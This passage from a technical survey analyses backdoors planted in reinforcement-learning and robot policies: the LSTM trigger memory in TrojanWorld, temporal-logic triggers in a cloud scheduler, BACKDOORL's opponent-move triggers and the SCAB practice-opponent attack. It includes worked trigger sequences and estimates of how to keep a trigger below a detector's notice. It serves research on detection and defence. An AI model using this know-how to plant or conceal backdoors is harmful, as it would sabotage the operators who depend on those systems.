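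The formula leaves out the feedback from a unit's output to its own input, and with feedback a value need not fade at all. Take a unit with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.1, an open output gate and new content equal to $\tanh(10h)$, where $h$ is the unit's last output:

$$c_{t+1} = 0.9\,c_t + 0.1\tanh(10\tanh c_t).$$

If $c_t = 1$, the new content is almost exactly 1, and the next value is $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$. If a disturbance pushes the value down to 0.5, the next step brings it to 0.55, and it climbs back towards 1. The value −1 is stable in the same way. The unit therefore works as a switch, with −1 for off and 1 for on. It holds either setting indefinitely, even though the table lists a memory of only about a minute for a forget gate of 0.9.

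The same feedback makes the switch vulnerable, because any input that pushes the value past 0 sends it to the opposite setting, where it stays. Hidden states usually start at zero, so this switch would also need some steps at the beginning of a run to settle at "off". That would match the explanation Yang and colleagues give for the 7×7 grid, but they did not examine whether their units work this way.

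### Memory in newer kinds of policy

*TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests trigger memory by planting backdoors in three agents that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of different actions. The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears halfway through a run and stays in view for 16% of the run. The attacker wants the agent to take a fixed target action. The table shows the average distance between the agent's action and that target in two simulated movement tasks, where 0 is a perfect match.

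| Agent | Memory | Sphere in view | After the sphere has gone | Same agent without a backdoor, after the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | recurrent | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| DreamerV3 | recurrent | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| TD-MPC2 | short window | 0.217 | 0.866 | 0.880 |

The two recurrent agents kept taking the attacker's action after the sphere disappeared. TD-MPC2, which replans from a few recent observations, returned to nearly normal behaviour. In one task, spinning an object with a simulated finger, it lost only 18% of its score when the sphere appeared briefly, but 99.8% when the sphere stayed in view for the whole run.

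Recurrent memory alone did not produce the lasting effect. Huang and colleagues included a training term that rewarded the target action during the first eight steps after the sphere's removal. When they left it out, DreamerV3 still took the target action while the sphere was in view of its camera, but the distance afterwards rose from 0.008 to 0.799 in the finger task, most of the way back to normal. With the term, the behaviour lasted for the rest of the run, about 170 steps, although the agent had trained on only eight. This looks more like a switch than a fading value, though in two other tasks the effect weakened gradually. Huang and colleagues describe a "decision basin", a region of the hidden state in which the agent remains once the sphere has pushed it there, but they do not claim that the region is truly stable.

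Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for transformers in *TrojanTO*. They planted backdoors in Decision Transformers, which choose each action from a window of recent states, actions and expected rewards. A trigger in one step made the policy repeat a target action for a set number of further steps. They measured an overall score that combines attack success with performance when no trigger is present. Raising the number of further steps from zero to 15 lowered this score only slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88 for a simulated hopping robot and from 0.99 to 0.97 for a walking one.

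Dai and colleagues write that the window, which is fewer than 20 steps long in their example, sets a fundamental limit because the backdoor switches off once the trigger has left the window. This claim seems too strong, because a policy can also use the past actions in its window as memory, but they did not test this.

Robots controlled by language models often keep their memory as text that the model rereads at each step. The household agents in *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) receive the current camera image and a written history of their actions. After a trigger object such as a knife comes into view, they carry out an attacker's plan averaging nine steps. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) made a robot stop after a sequence of three of its own moves. They wrote this rule into the model's instructions in plain words, so the backdoor involves no learned memory.

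State-space models are a newer type of recurrent network whose update is linear in the old state. No published study appears to have measured how long a planted trigger lasts in a control policy built on one. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) analyses a related weakness in language models of this type. Certain words each shrink the old state by at least a fixed factor, so a short run of them makes the latest input outweigh everything before it. The same effect could presumably erase a stored trigger, but nobody seems to have tried this on a controller.

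### When an ordinary run sets off the backdoor

In the empty 23×23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's corner every time, although no patch ever appeared. An empty grid is the same in all 1,000 runs, so the 0% in the table is one result repeated. In the internal recordings, the step-type units left their normal range somewhere between steps 23 and 30, as they would have after a patch, and the agent changed its goal. Yang and colleagues call this an unintentional trigger. They also found the reverse case, in which a real patch switched the agent to the attacker's goal and an ordinary stretch of the run switched it back at step 20.

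The results in grids with holes suggest that accidental activations were more widespread. In every grid of side 23 or more, the backdoored agent succeeded more often with the trigger than without it. The gap was largest in the 27×27 grid, where it reached the attacker's corner 99.6% of the time with the trigger but succeeded only 79.5% of the time without it. Since the agent could cross that grid, most of its failures without the trigger were probably accidental activations. The paper doesn't separate these from falls into holes.

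Yang and colleagues suspect that the agent overwrites its stored goal when an input gate suddenly opens fully or a forget gate drops. Most of the accidental triggers they found occurred in grids very different from the training grid, and an agent trained among 30 holes would rarely have seen a long series of empty views. The larger grid also takes longer to cross, so the agent may have had little practice holding the "off" value for that long.

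The intended trigger was instant, but the accidental one was a sequence of ordinary observations and actions that nobody had trained the policy to respond to. Policies without a backdoor have a similar weakness. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) trained clean agents on simple video games, using seven kinds of memory, including a state-space model and a transformer. Noise in one frame could change an agent's choices much later, and so could shuffling the first few observations of a run, even though each was normal by itself. Such a disturbance leads to some poor decisions in a clean agent, but in a backdoored agent it can switch on a complete second policy.

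### Missed triggers and false firings

The attacker can make accidental activation rarer, but usually the backdoor then also responds to fewer real triggers. Suppose the hidden behaviour starts when a stored value passes a threshold. Real triggers raise the value by varying amounts, and ordinary runs sometimes raise it too, so a higher threshold prevents some false activations but also some real ones. Yang and colleagues describe this trade-off in terms of precision, the share of activations that a real trigger caused, and recall, the share of real triggers that cause an activation.

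They expect attackers to favour precision over recall, and a calculation for the tank supports this. A backdoor that fires by accident once in 100,000 steps would do so about 2.6 times in a month of continuous operation. An attacker who uses the trigger once a month would then cause little more than a quarter of the activations, and the owner would start investigating overflows that the attacker never planned. A missed trigger matters much less, since the attacker can repeat it. With a recall of 50%, at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 75% of the time.

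Yang and colleagues suggest a large penalty during training whenever the hidden policy starts without a trigger, which should raise precision and lower recall. They also suggest training on more varied grids, but report no test of either idea. The trade-off applies to a given policy, and better training can reduce both false activations and missed triggers. When Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor by ordinary fine-tuning, up to 80% of inputs without the trigger object activated it, and many real triggers failed. They then added pairs of examples with the same history and scene, one with the object and one without. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 39%.

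Huang and colleagues instead measure false firings as the share of decisions in clean runs that come very close to the target action. For DreamerV3 in the finger task, this share was at most 0.05%. In a tank controller, the same rate would mean about four such decisions a day. Nobody would notice them if each lasted a single step, but the tank could overflow four times a day if each set a switch in the hidden state.

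## Can a run of ordinary readings be a trigger?

A run of ordinary readings can serve as a trigger if the readings are related to one another in an unusual way. Yu and colleagues presented such an attack at a communications conference in December 2022, using a policy that assigns computing jobs to machines in a cloud data centre. In their attack, the attacker decides in advance which ordinary observations should switch the backdoor on, whereas in the grid experiments of Yang and colleagues, ordinary observations had done so by accident.

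### A trigger written as a formula

The trigger is a logical formula about readings that the policy can't influence, such as the lengths of incoming jobs. Each basic condition adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two readings and compares the result with a constant. The attacker joins several conditions with "and", "or" and "if-then-else". Every trigger that Yu and colleagues give uses subtraction, as in $d_2 - d_3 > 0.4$, where $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the second and third readings.

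They call this a temporal logic formula. It doesn't use "eventually", "until" or any of the other operators that normally let temporal logic describe an open-ended stretch of time, so a program can check it from a fixed number of recent readings.

Adding the same amount to every reading leaves the differences unchanged, so the attacker can start the sequence at any level. A trigger based on differences also requires the policy to remember more than the toy tank trigger did, since that one needed only a count of matched steps. A condition on $d_3 - d_0$ compares the newest reading with one from three steps earlier, so the hidden state has to keep something close to the older value.

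### A worked example

The paper's example is a series of seven scaled readings: 0.21, 0.83, 0.42, 0.47, 0.05, 0.17, 0.8. The trigger is supposed to be complete at 0.17, which makes the relevant window 0.42, 0.47, 0.05, 0.17. The printed formula is

$$\tau = \varphi_{(1,2)} \wedge \varphi_{(2,3)} \wedge \text{ite}(\varphi_{(1,3)}, \varphi_{(2,4)}, \varphi_{(4,1)}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", each $\varphi$ is a condition on the two numbered readings, and $\text{ite}(A, B, C)$ means "if $A$ then $B$, otherwise $C$". The conditions listed under the formula do not quite match it. The list has no $\varphi_{(1,3)}$ or $\varphi_{(2,4)}$, but it does have $\varphi_{(3,4)}$ and $\varphi_{(4,2)}$, which the formula never uses. Presumably these are the missing two under other names. On that reading, the window works out as follows.

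| Condition | Value in the window | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1 - d_2 < 0.01$ | −0.05 | true |
| $d_2 - d_3 > 0.4$ | 0.42 | true |
| if $d_3 - d_4 < -0.1$ | −0.12 | true, so the "then" condition applies |
| then $d_4 - d_2 > -0.35$ | −0.30 | true |
| otherwise $d_4 - d_1 < 0.1$ | −0.25 | not needed, but also true |

The trigger is present. Since the "then" and "otherwise" conditions both hold, it would be present whatever $\varphi_{(1,3)}$ was meant to be.

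The first four readings of the series, 0.21, 0.83, 0.42 and 0.47, nearly form a trigger. They meet the first two conditions, with differences of −0.62 and 0.41, but fail both branches of the third, with −0.36 against a limit of −0.35 and 0.26 against a limit of 0.1. The other two windows fail the first condition, so the series contains exactly one trigger.

### The scheduling task

The simulated data centre has ten virtual machines, five suited to jobs that mainly compute and five to jobs that mainly read and write data. One job arrives at each step, and a run has 1,000 jobs, half of each type. The policy picks a machine, and the job joins that machine's queue. Job lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 million instructions and a standard deviation of 20 million. Each machine processes 2,000 million instructions per second, so an average job takes a tenth of a second on a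 suitable machine. The policy receives 11 numbers: the job's type, its length and the waiting times at nine of the machines.

The reward for each job is

$$r = \frac{\text{job length} / \text{machine speed}}{\text{response time}},$$

where the response time is the time the job spends waiting plus the time it takes to run. A job sent to a suitable idle machine earns 1, and a job that waits as long as it runs earns 0.5. The paper's formula for the running time seems to contain a slip. As printed, it halves the running time on the wrong type of machine, which would allow rewards of up to 2. The text describes this term as a punishment and puts rewards between 0 and 1, so the wrong machine presumably doubles the running time.

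The attacker is a contractor who trains the policy for its owner and afterwards needs only a customer account to submit jobs whose lengths satisfy the formula. Other customers' jobs could arrive in between and break up the sequence, a problem that Yu and colleagues don't discuss. Sending the jobs in a quick burst would mostly avoid it. If the other customers together send 20 jobs per second at random times, the chance that none arrives during a ten-millisecond burst is $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%.

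### Teaching the policy to do the opposite

The policy is a deep recurrent Q-network, a design from Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. A Q-network estimates, for each possible action, the return that will follow if the agent takes that action now, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After a step with reward $r_t$, training moves the estimate towards the target

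$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a} \hat{Q}(o_{t+1}, a).$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the network, which training updates only occasionally (every 50 steps in the scheduling task) to keep the targets stable. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of a standard game-playing network with an LSTM and tested it on a version of Pong that blanked each frame with probability one half. The network received one frame at a time, yet some of its LSTM units learned to detect events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle.

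Yu and colleagues used two LSTM layers of 64 units and a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten steps by Murphy's rule of thumb. They planted the backdoor by picking random positions in each training run and changing the readings there to satisfy the formula. They then replaced the reward $r$ with $1 - r$ for a set number of steps $L$, starting at the last reading of each trigger.

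Suppose an idle machine earns the policy a reward of 1 and a congested one 0.2, and the best estimate for the next step is 8 either way. The targets are then $1 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.2$ for the idle machine and 7.4 for the congested one, so the policy learns to prefer the idle one. If the rewards are reversed, to 0 and 0.8, the targets are 7.2 and 8.0, and the policy learns to prefer the congested one. The hidden state determines which preference applies.

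Ordinary Q-networks train on stored steps in random order, which would destroy any pattern across steps, so Yu and colleagues trained on unbroken sequences. Hausknecht and Stone point out that an LSTM restarted with an empty memory for each training sequence struggles to learn dependencies longer than that sequence, so each sequence needs to be long enough to cover the trigger and its effect. A trigger of four readings with an effect of seven steps takes ten steps, because the first reversed reward falls on the last reading.

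The attack also limits how much of the data it alters. If a trigger has $n$ readings and a run of $N$ jobs contains $k$ triggers, then $kn/N$ must stay below a cap $\lambda$. The paper gives no value for $\lambda$. If it were 5%, a run of 1,000 jobs could contain twelve four-step triggers, with 48 altered readings. But the cap doesn't count the reversed rewards. The twelve triggers would reverse 84 rewards if each effect lasted seven steps, and 504, more than half the run, if each lasted 42. So even with a low cap, someone inspecting the training data might find many altered rewards.

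### Four triggers and their results

The readings in the four test triggers start at $d_0$, and all the limits are differences.

| Trigger | Conditions | Readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $d_1-d_0$ from −3 to −2.6; $d_2-d_1$ from 90 to 100; $d_3-d_2$ from −25 to −12; $d_3-d_0$ from 70 to 79 | 4 | 7 steps |
| 2 | $d_1-d_0$ from 80 to 81.8; $d_2-d_1$ from 8 to 10 or from −20 to −17.2; $d_3-d_2$ from −50 to −48.5 | 4 | 4 steps |
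| 3 | $d_1-d_0$ from 20 to 20.8; $d_2-d_1$ from −8 to −3.5; $d_3-d_1$ from −25 to −22.5; if $d_2-d_1$ is below −6, $d_4-d_3$ from 43 to 50, otherwise from −90 to −85 | 5 | 6 steps |
| 4 | $d_2-d_0$ from 89.5 to 90; $d_3-d_2$ from −27 to −26; $d_4-d_3$ from 5 to 9.3; $d_5-d_1$ from 8 to 10 | 6 | 3 steps |

Yu and colleagues trained and tested each backdoor at five workloads, from 10 to 30 jobs per second. The results below are averages over these workloads.

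| Trigger | Attack success | Persistence | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 96.8% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 4 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

Over all four triggers, attack success averages 97.8% and clean performance 97.5%. The paper's abstract gives these two figures the wrong way round.

Persistence is a measure that Yu and colleagues introduced to check whether the hidden behaviour lasts as long as the attacker intended:

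$$\text{persistence} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{designed}} - D_{\text{present}}|}{D_{\text{designed}}}.$$

$D_{\text{designed}}$ is the intended number of steps and $D_{\text{present}}$ the actual number. If the designed length is seven steps, an effect lasting six or eight steps scores 86%, and one lasting 14 steps scores zero. The 98.8% for trigger 1 corresponds to an average error of 0.08 steps, equivalent to about one activation in twelve lasting one step too long or too short. The policy has therefore learned to stop the effect as well as start it, which Yang and colleagues' agents did not have to do.

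The persistence measure probably leaves out triggers that failed altogether. For trigger 3 at 10 jobs per second, persistence is 93% and attack success is 91%. If each failed trigger counted as an effect lasting zero steps, persistence could not be higher than attack success.

The four triggers don't support Yu and colleagues' claim that a longer effect raises attack success, since Trigger 3 has the second-longest effect and the lowest success rate. The triggers also differ in length, in the width of their limits and in their logical structure, and four cases are too few to separate the influence of each. Clean performance was slightly lower for the two triggers with long effects, at about 97%, than for the two with short effects, which reached 98% or more.

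### Why the if-then-else trigger was hardest

Training settled within about 500 rounds for most of the backdoors but took longer for trigger 3, the only one with an if-then-else clause. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the clause's complexity. Widening the LSTM layers to 128 units helped, and using four layers instead of two helped more. These results support their explanation, although a larger network might help with any difficult pattern.

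Under this clause, whether the last reading completes the trigger depends on an earlier one. If $d_2$ was more than 6 below $d_1$, a final rise of 45 completes the trigger. If it was only 5 below, the same rise doesn't match, and the trigger needs a fall of 85 to 90 instead. A network can't represent this rule by adding a fixed amount to one memory entry for each matching step. It has to record which case applies, keep that record while another reading comes in, and then respond to the final reading in opposite ways depending on the case.

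Trigger 3 also had the lowest success rate in any single test, 91% at 10 jobs per second, but it improved to 99% at 30. The paper attributes this to damaging actions being easier to find under a heavier workload. That is plausible, since a policy can't easily make jobs wait when most machines are idle. But triggers 1 and 4 each reached 99% at the lowest workload, so the difficulty of learning the clause probably matters too.

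### How ordinary are the readings?

Yu and colleagues don't explicitly say which readings the four triggers refer to. Job lengths fit best, because they are the only numerical input that the policy's choices don't affect and because the triggers' limits are on the right scale. Suppose the readings are independent job lengths with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The lengths 157.8, 155, 250 and 232 satisfy trigger 1, because their successive differences are −2.8, 95 and −18, and the last length is 74.2 more than the first.

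The most extreme of these lengths, 250, is 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. About 12 jobs in every 1,000 are at least that far out, so an alarm set to catch it would go off frequently. The jump from 155 to 250 is more unusual. The difference between two independent lengths has a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2} \approx 28.3$, so a jump of 95 is 3.4 standard deviations.

The readings look ordinary only if the attacker starts with a shorter job than average. If the first job had the average length of 200, the same differences would lead to a third job of about 292, which is 4.6 standard deviations above the mean and easy to spot on its own. The paper does not say how the training procedure chose the starting length. If the procedure inserted many such outliers, the network may have learned to react partly to a single very long job, which would make the backdoor partly an instant trigger.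 Training a memoryless policy on the same data, as Yu and Liu later did for their driving attack, would have settled this, but the paper includes no such comparison.

### How often would the trigger occur by chance?

On the same assumptions, the chance that four random job lengths satisfy trigger 1 is the product of three numbers. The second job is 2.6 to 3 shorter than the first in 0.56% of cases. Given that, the third job is 90 to 100 longer than the second in 0.012% of cases. (Without the first condition this figure would be 0.05%, but now the first two jobs both have to be unusually short.) Given both, the fourth job meets the two remaining conditions about 2.1% of the time. Hence

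$$P(\text{match}) \approx 0.0056 \times 0.00012 \times 0.021 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one in 70 million.

A buyer who did 10,000 test runs of 1,000 jobs each would have about a 13% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. If the trigger did occur, it would slow down seven of the ten million jobs, too few to noticeably change the average score. In live use, at 20 jobs per second, the trigger would occur by accident about once in 40 days. That is rare enough for the attacker, since a brief slowdown every few weeks would be unlikely to start an investigation.

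Checking the difference in length between successive jobs is more promising. An operator could log every job that is at least 90 longer than the one before. Under the same assumptions, this happens about once in 1,370 jobs, or about 1,260 times a day at 20 jobs per second. That is far too often for an alarm, but the log would contain every real use of trigger 1, followed by a group of slow jobs. The log would be less useful for testing in advance, because only about one in 50,000 of these jumps belongs to a complete trigger.

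This check would miss Trigger 4. Its large difference is between readings two steps apart, so the attacker can spread the rise over both steps. The lengths 155, 200, 244.75, 218.25, 225.25 and 209 satisfy the trigger, but no two neighbours differ by more than 45, or 1.6 standard deviations. To catch this sequence, the operator would also have to compare readings two steps apart, where the rise of 89.75 is 3.2 standard deviations. An operator who doesn't know the trigger's formula can't tell in advance which comparisons matter, and each additional comparison causes more false alarms.

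Independent readings also make the attacker's task easier. Real customers often send many similar jobs in a row, which would make a sudden jump more conspicuous. In the water tank, the level barely moves in ten seconds, so a jump of several standard deviations would look like a broken sensor. An attacker there would have to build the trigger from small rises and falls that the policy could tell apart from normal variation.

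### Did the policy learn the exact formula?

The one-in-70-million figure applies to the formula, and the trained network may respond to a wider range of sequences. The first condition of trigger 1 allows a range of only 0.4 on readings that typically differ by 20 or 30. If the network ignored $d_0$ and responded whenever the middle two conditions held, it would still respond to every real trigger. It would also respond by accident about once in 17,500 jobs, or every 15 minutes at 20 jobs per second. With seven slow jobs each time, this would affect 0.04% of all jobs, too few to change clean performance noticeably.

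Yu and colleagues report no test with sequences that almost satisfy the formula, so we can't tell from the published results whether the trigger is the exact one or this looser one. An attacker can also train the policy not to respond to such near misses. Chen et al. (2025) did this for a driving attack in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents*, by adding movements that resemble the trigger but must not activate the backdoor. A looser trigger would help a defender, because random testing would find it thousands of times sooner.

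### How much harm, and against which defences?

The only harm in these experiments is slower scheduling in one simulator, and the paper counts any drop in performance after a trigger as a success, however small. As a rough calculation, if jobs arrive at 20 per second and the policy sends seven in a row to one idle machine, about half of them of the wrong type, the seventh would finish after about 0.75 seconds instead of 0.1. When the trigger's effect ends, normal scheduling resumes and the delays soon disappear. A second trigger shortly after the first does more damage because the queue hasn't cleared.

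Yu and colleagues generally kept triggers and effects to ten steps or fewer, but they also tried trigger 1 with a 42-step effect and, in a separate test, raised the workload to 55 jobs per second. Both changes made the slowdown worse. They published only plots of these tests, without success or persistence rates, so it is unclear how reliably the policy sustains the effect for all 42 steps. By the same rough calculation, misdirecting 42 jobs would delay the last one by about four seconds.

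*Fox in the Henhouse* raises a more basic objection, listing this attack among those that assume so much access to the victim that the attacker would not need a backdoor. This seems too strong for outsourced training, where a contractor can influence the policy after delivery only through the trigger. A fairer objection is that the attacker may gain little, since a customer could cause similar delays by submitting a few dozen extra jobs at once, without tampering with the policy. The method would matter more in a system where seven bad decisions in a row can do lasting damage.

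The abstract also claims excellent "sustainability", which the paper defines as remaining effective under common defences, but the evaluation reports no test of any defence. The conclusion leaves designing defences to future work. Yu and Liu later tested two detectors, but only on their driving attack.

In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu and colleagues tested three defences on an attack that they describe as similar to the scheduling one. The policies played Atari games, and the trigger was a patch that appeared in the four corners of the picture in clockwise order over four steps. Two of the defences, BIRD and SHINE, try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. They restored 74% and 88% of the performance lost to the attack. The third, BehaviorGuard, monitors the policy's action probabilities for drift and corrects its actions, and it restored 98%. However, the patch is a foreign object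 in each of the four pictures, so a defence could find something wrong in any one of them. A job length of 155 or 250 doesn't look wrong on its own, so the success of BIRD and SHINE against the patches is weak evidence of how they would perform against the formula triggers.

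## Can an opponent's moves be a trigger?

An attacker who controls only an opponent can trigger a backdoor by making it move in a certain way. In the cloud-scheduling attack, the attacker chose job lengths, which the policy received directly as readings. The attack in BACKDOORL, by Wang and colleagues, is less direct. The policies control simulated robots that compete in pairs, and the attacker's robot affects the victim's observations only through its own movements. The paper compares this to traffic, where an attacker can drive into view of another car's camera but can't make a landmark disappear.

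The victim's owner gets the finished policy from the attacker. Wang and colleagues assume that the owner can inspect the program for suspicious code but can't find a backdoor in the network's parameters.

The attack was tested in four contests. Two are versions of Run to Goal, one with four-legged "ants" and one with humanoids, in which two robots start face to face and race to opposite finish lines. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a humanoid wins if it has touched its opponent and is still standing after the opponent falls.

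### Training a policy to lose on cue

The first stage produces a policy that loses quickly. Wang and colleagues adapted a method that Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, had used to train opponents against a fixed victim. They kept the opponent fixed instead and trained the other robot to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (c - R_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the robot's ordinary reward and $c$ is a negative constant. The minus sign in front of $R_t$ makes losing worthwhile, and $c$ is a charge for every step the robot takes to lose.

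A robot that does nothing also loses, but more slowly. In the ants' race, an idle robot blocks the opponent's path, so a robot meant to lose quickly should first step aside. Training cut the average time to lose from 266 steps to 223 in that race, and from 110 to 54 in the humanoid race. It cut the time by 12% and 34% in the other two contests.

How quickly the victim loses matters because the LSTM's memory of the trigger fades. Wang and colleagues expect it to last hundreds of steps at most. With a forget gate of 0.99, a stored value keeps 58% of its size after 54 steps and 33% after 110. In *PolicyCleanse*, a paper on detecting such backdoors, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) trained victims that took 14% to 59% longer to lose. The attack became much weaker, and in three of the four contests these victims failed about as rarely as clean agents. They had also learned a less damaging losing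 policy, so fading memory may not be the only reason.

The second stage uses a hand-written program that plays to win until the trigger occurs and then switches to the losing policy. A second program controls the opponent. It starts the trigger with a set probability, completes it and then plays to win. Wang and colleagues had the two programs play each other and recorded the games. The first program already does what the attacker wants, but an owner who read its code would see the switch.

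In the third stage, a two-layer LSTM learns to imitate the recorded victim through behavioural cloning, which adjusts the LSTM's parameters to reduce the difference between its action and the recorded one at each step. The recordings leave out the trigger flag, so the LSTM has to infer it from its observations. The backdoor was stable after about 150 passes through the data.

### Results in the four contests

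The main trigger is an opponent that stands still. It does this at the start of the game in every contest except Sumo, where it stands still only after around 60 steps because a win requires contact. The BACKDOORL paper doesn't state how long the opponent stands still in the main experiment, but Guo and colleagues give 25 steps as the default. The table shows the percentage of games the victim won, tied and lost.

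| Contest | Trigger: win / tie / loss | No trigger: win / tie / loss | Two normal agents: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ants | 23.8 / 2.4 / 73.8 | 49.9 / 5.1 / 45.0 | 51.0 / 3.0 / 46.0 |
| Run to Goal, humanoids | 9.9 / 69.3 / 20.8 | 47.1 / 0.7 / 52.2 | 47.4 / 1.4 / 51.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0 / 0 / 83.0 | 49.9 / 0 / 50.1 | 49.5 / 0 / 50.5 |
| Sumo | 10.9 / 54.7 / 34.4 | 28.1 / 42.2 / 29.7 | 35.5 / 34.4 / 30.1 |

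The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. Without it, the backdoored agents won about as often as normal agents in three contests. But in Sumo they won 28.1% of games, compared with 35.5% for normal agents, and a careful buyer might notice that gap.

Most triggered games in the humanoid race ended in ties. Wang and colleagues write that the trigger raised the victim's losses by 4% to 33%, but in this race losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. They count the extra ties as a success because the victim wins less often. But an attacker who wants to win the race does better by playing normally, since the victim's losses are the attacker's wins. They don't explain the ties. Standing still may have made the attacker lose its balance and fall, which would keep it from reaching the finish line.

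### Longer triggers and more poisoned games

Wang and colleagues also varied how long the opponent stands still. The figures are the victim's win rates in per cent.

| Trigger length | Run to Goal, ants | Run to Goal, humanoids | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 40.9 | 11.2 | 27.8 | 15.9 |
| 10 steps | 31.7 | 14.9 | 19.9 | 8.7 |
| 30 steps | 16.5 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 50 steps | 17.4 | 0 | 0 | 9.1 |
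| 100 steps | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 8.7 |

Longer triggers generally did more harm. In Sumo, the victim's win rate hardly changed beyond ten steps, but losses replaced many ties, rising from 4.5% at ten steps to 32.1% at 30. The ants' race gives the clearest evidence of a backdoor. The victim lost 94% of the races in which its opponent stood still for 100 steps, despite the long head start. A clean ant would presumably have won more often than usual, unless the motionless opponent was in its way.

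The five-step trigger is a better test of memory than the long triggers. The fast-losing policy needs about 63 steps to lose You Shall Not Pass, so a 100-step trigger may still be under way when the victim loses. The five-step trigger cut the victim's win rate in that contest from 49.9% to 27.8%.

The attack also needs many poisoned games. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in the ants' race. At 10%, the triggered victim won 44.2% of races, not much below the 49.9% it won without a trigger in the main experiment. At 40%, it won 26.0%. They warn that a higher rate makes the attack less stealthy but don't report how the victims at each rate played without the trigger.

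### Is standing still a sequence or a posture?

The victim may be able to recognise from a single observation that the opponent has been standing still for 25 steps. According to Gleave and colleagues, the robots in this family of contests observe the position, velocity and contact forces of their own joints, but only the position of the opponent's joints, so one observation shows the opponent's pose but not its speed. In three of the contests, however, the trigger comes at the start. By step 20 the victim has normally left its starting position, while the opponent is still in its own. A single observation shows both, so a memoryless policy could in principle tell this apart from a normal start. In that case, the trigger is a prolonged posture, and the LSTM needs its memory only to keep losing once the opponent moves.

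The bent left arm, which is more clearly a posture, worked better than standing still in all three humanoid contests and reduced the victim's wins in You Shall Not Pass to zero.

The Sumo trigger is more likely to depend on a sequence, because the opponent stops in mid-contest and could be in almost any pose. But Guo and colleagues found that backdoored Sumo agents often failed after any unusual action by an opponent, including the actions of an untrained one. They suspect that the agents had adapted too closely to normal opponents. Such an agent may react to any unusual behaviour without having learned to recognise stillness. Wang and colleagues didn't train a memoryless victim for comparison, so their results are stronger evidence that the effect persists than that the trigger is a sequence.

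### Would a clean agent lose too?

The "two normal agents" column measures ordinary play, and no row shows a clean agent facing the trigger. So some of the triggered losses might come from the opponent's strange behaviour rather than the backdoor.

Gleave and colleagues showed that an opponent's strange behaviour can be enough to make a policy fail. They trained an opponent for You Shall Not Pass that never stood up, yet it beat a clean runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. When they hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. The fallen opponent had been winning by changing what the runner observed, without physically blocking it.

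That opponent had trained specifically to exploit its victim. A lifeless opponent that applied no force won less than 1% of games in both You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. An opponent that stands still is more like the lifeless opponent than the trained one, so the backdoor probably caused most of the drop in those two contests.

Chen and colleagues later ran the missing comparison in the humanoid race, using backdoored agents trained with the BACKDOORL method on 2,000 ordinary and 500 poisoned episodes. Against opponents that used triggers, clean agents won 47.0% of games and backdoored agents won 34.7%. Normal agents in the original study won almost the same share, 47.4%, without any trigger, which suggests that the triggers did little to agents without a backdoor. The 12-point gap between clean and backdoored agents is a third of the drop that Wang and colleagues reported for this race, but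 the two figures aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues used different triggers, such as bending a limb or making a random series of movements.

### Can more training remove the backdoor?

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by training each victim on 1,000 normal games for 200 epochs. The victim's win rate against the trigger then rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the ants' race, from 17.0% to 23.8% in You Shall Not Pass and from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo. In these three games, the extra training recovered between a fifth and two thirds of the wins lost to the trigger. In the humanoid race, the win rate fell from 9.9% to 5.0%, which they attribute to overfitting. Another 500 epochs changed the results by no more than about one percentage point.

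Their explanation is that normal games strengthen the winning policy but rarely contain the trigger, so retraining on them does little to make the network unlearn how to lose. This fits the plateau, since more passes through the same games add no examples of how to behave after the trigger. They don't report how the retrained victims played without the trigger, so part of the improvement may come from better play in games where the trigger failed.

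### A practice opponent that plants the backdoor

The attacker in BACKDOORL controls the victim's entire training. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, the owner trains the policy and the attacker only supplies an opponent to practise against. A company training a self-driving car, for example, might fill its simulator with ready-made drivers from an outside supplier. The supplied agent sees only its own observations and makes only legal moves. It can't read or change the victim's observations, rewards or parameters.

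The attack, called SCAB (for supply-chain backdoor), switches the opponent between four modes:

1. **Winning.** The opponent plays normally and has a small chance of starting the trigger.
2. **Triggering.** It makes the trigger moves, which are four idle moves in the main experiments.
3. **Observing.** It plays normally while a separate network infers the victim's moves from changes in the picture. If the victim doesn't make the four moves the attacker wants, the opponent goes back to winning.
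4. **Rewarding.** If the victim does make them, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall.

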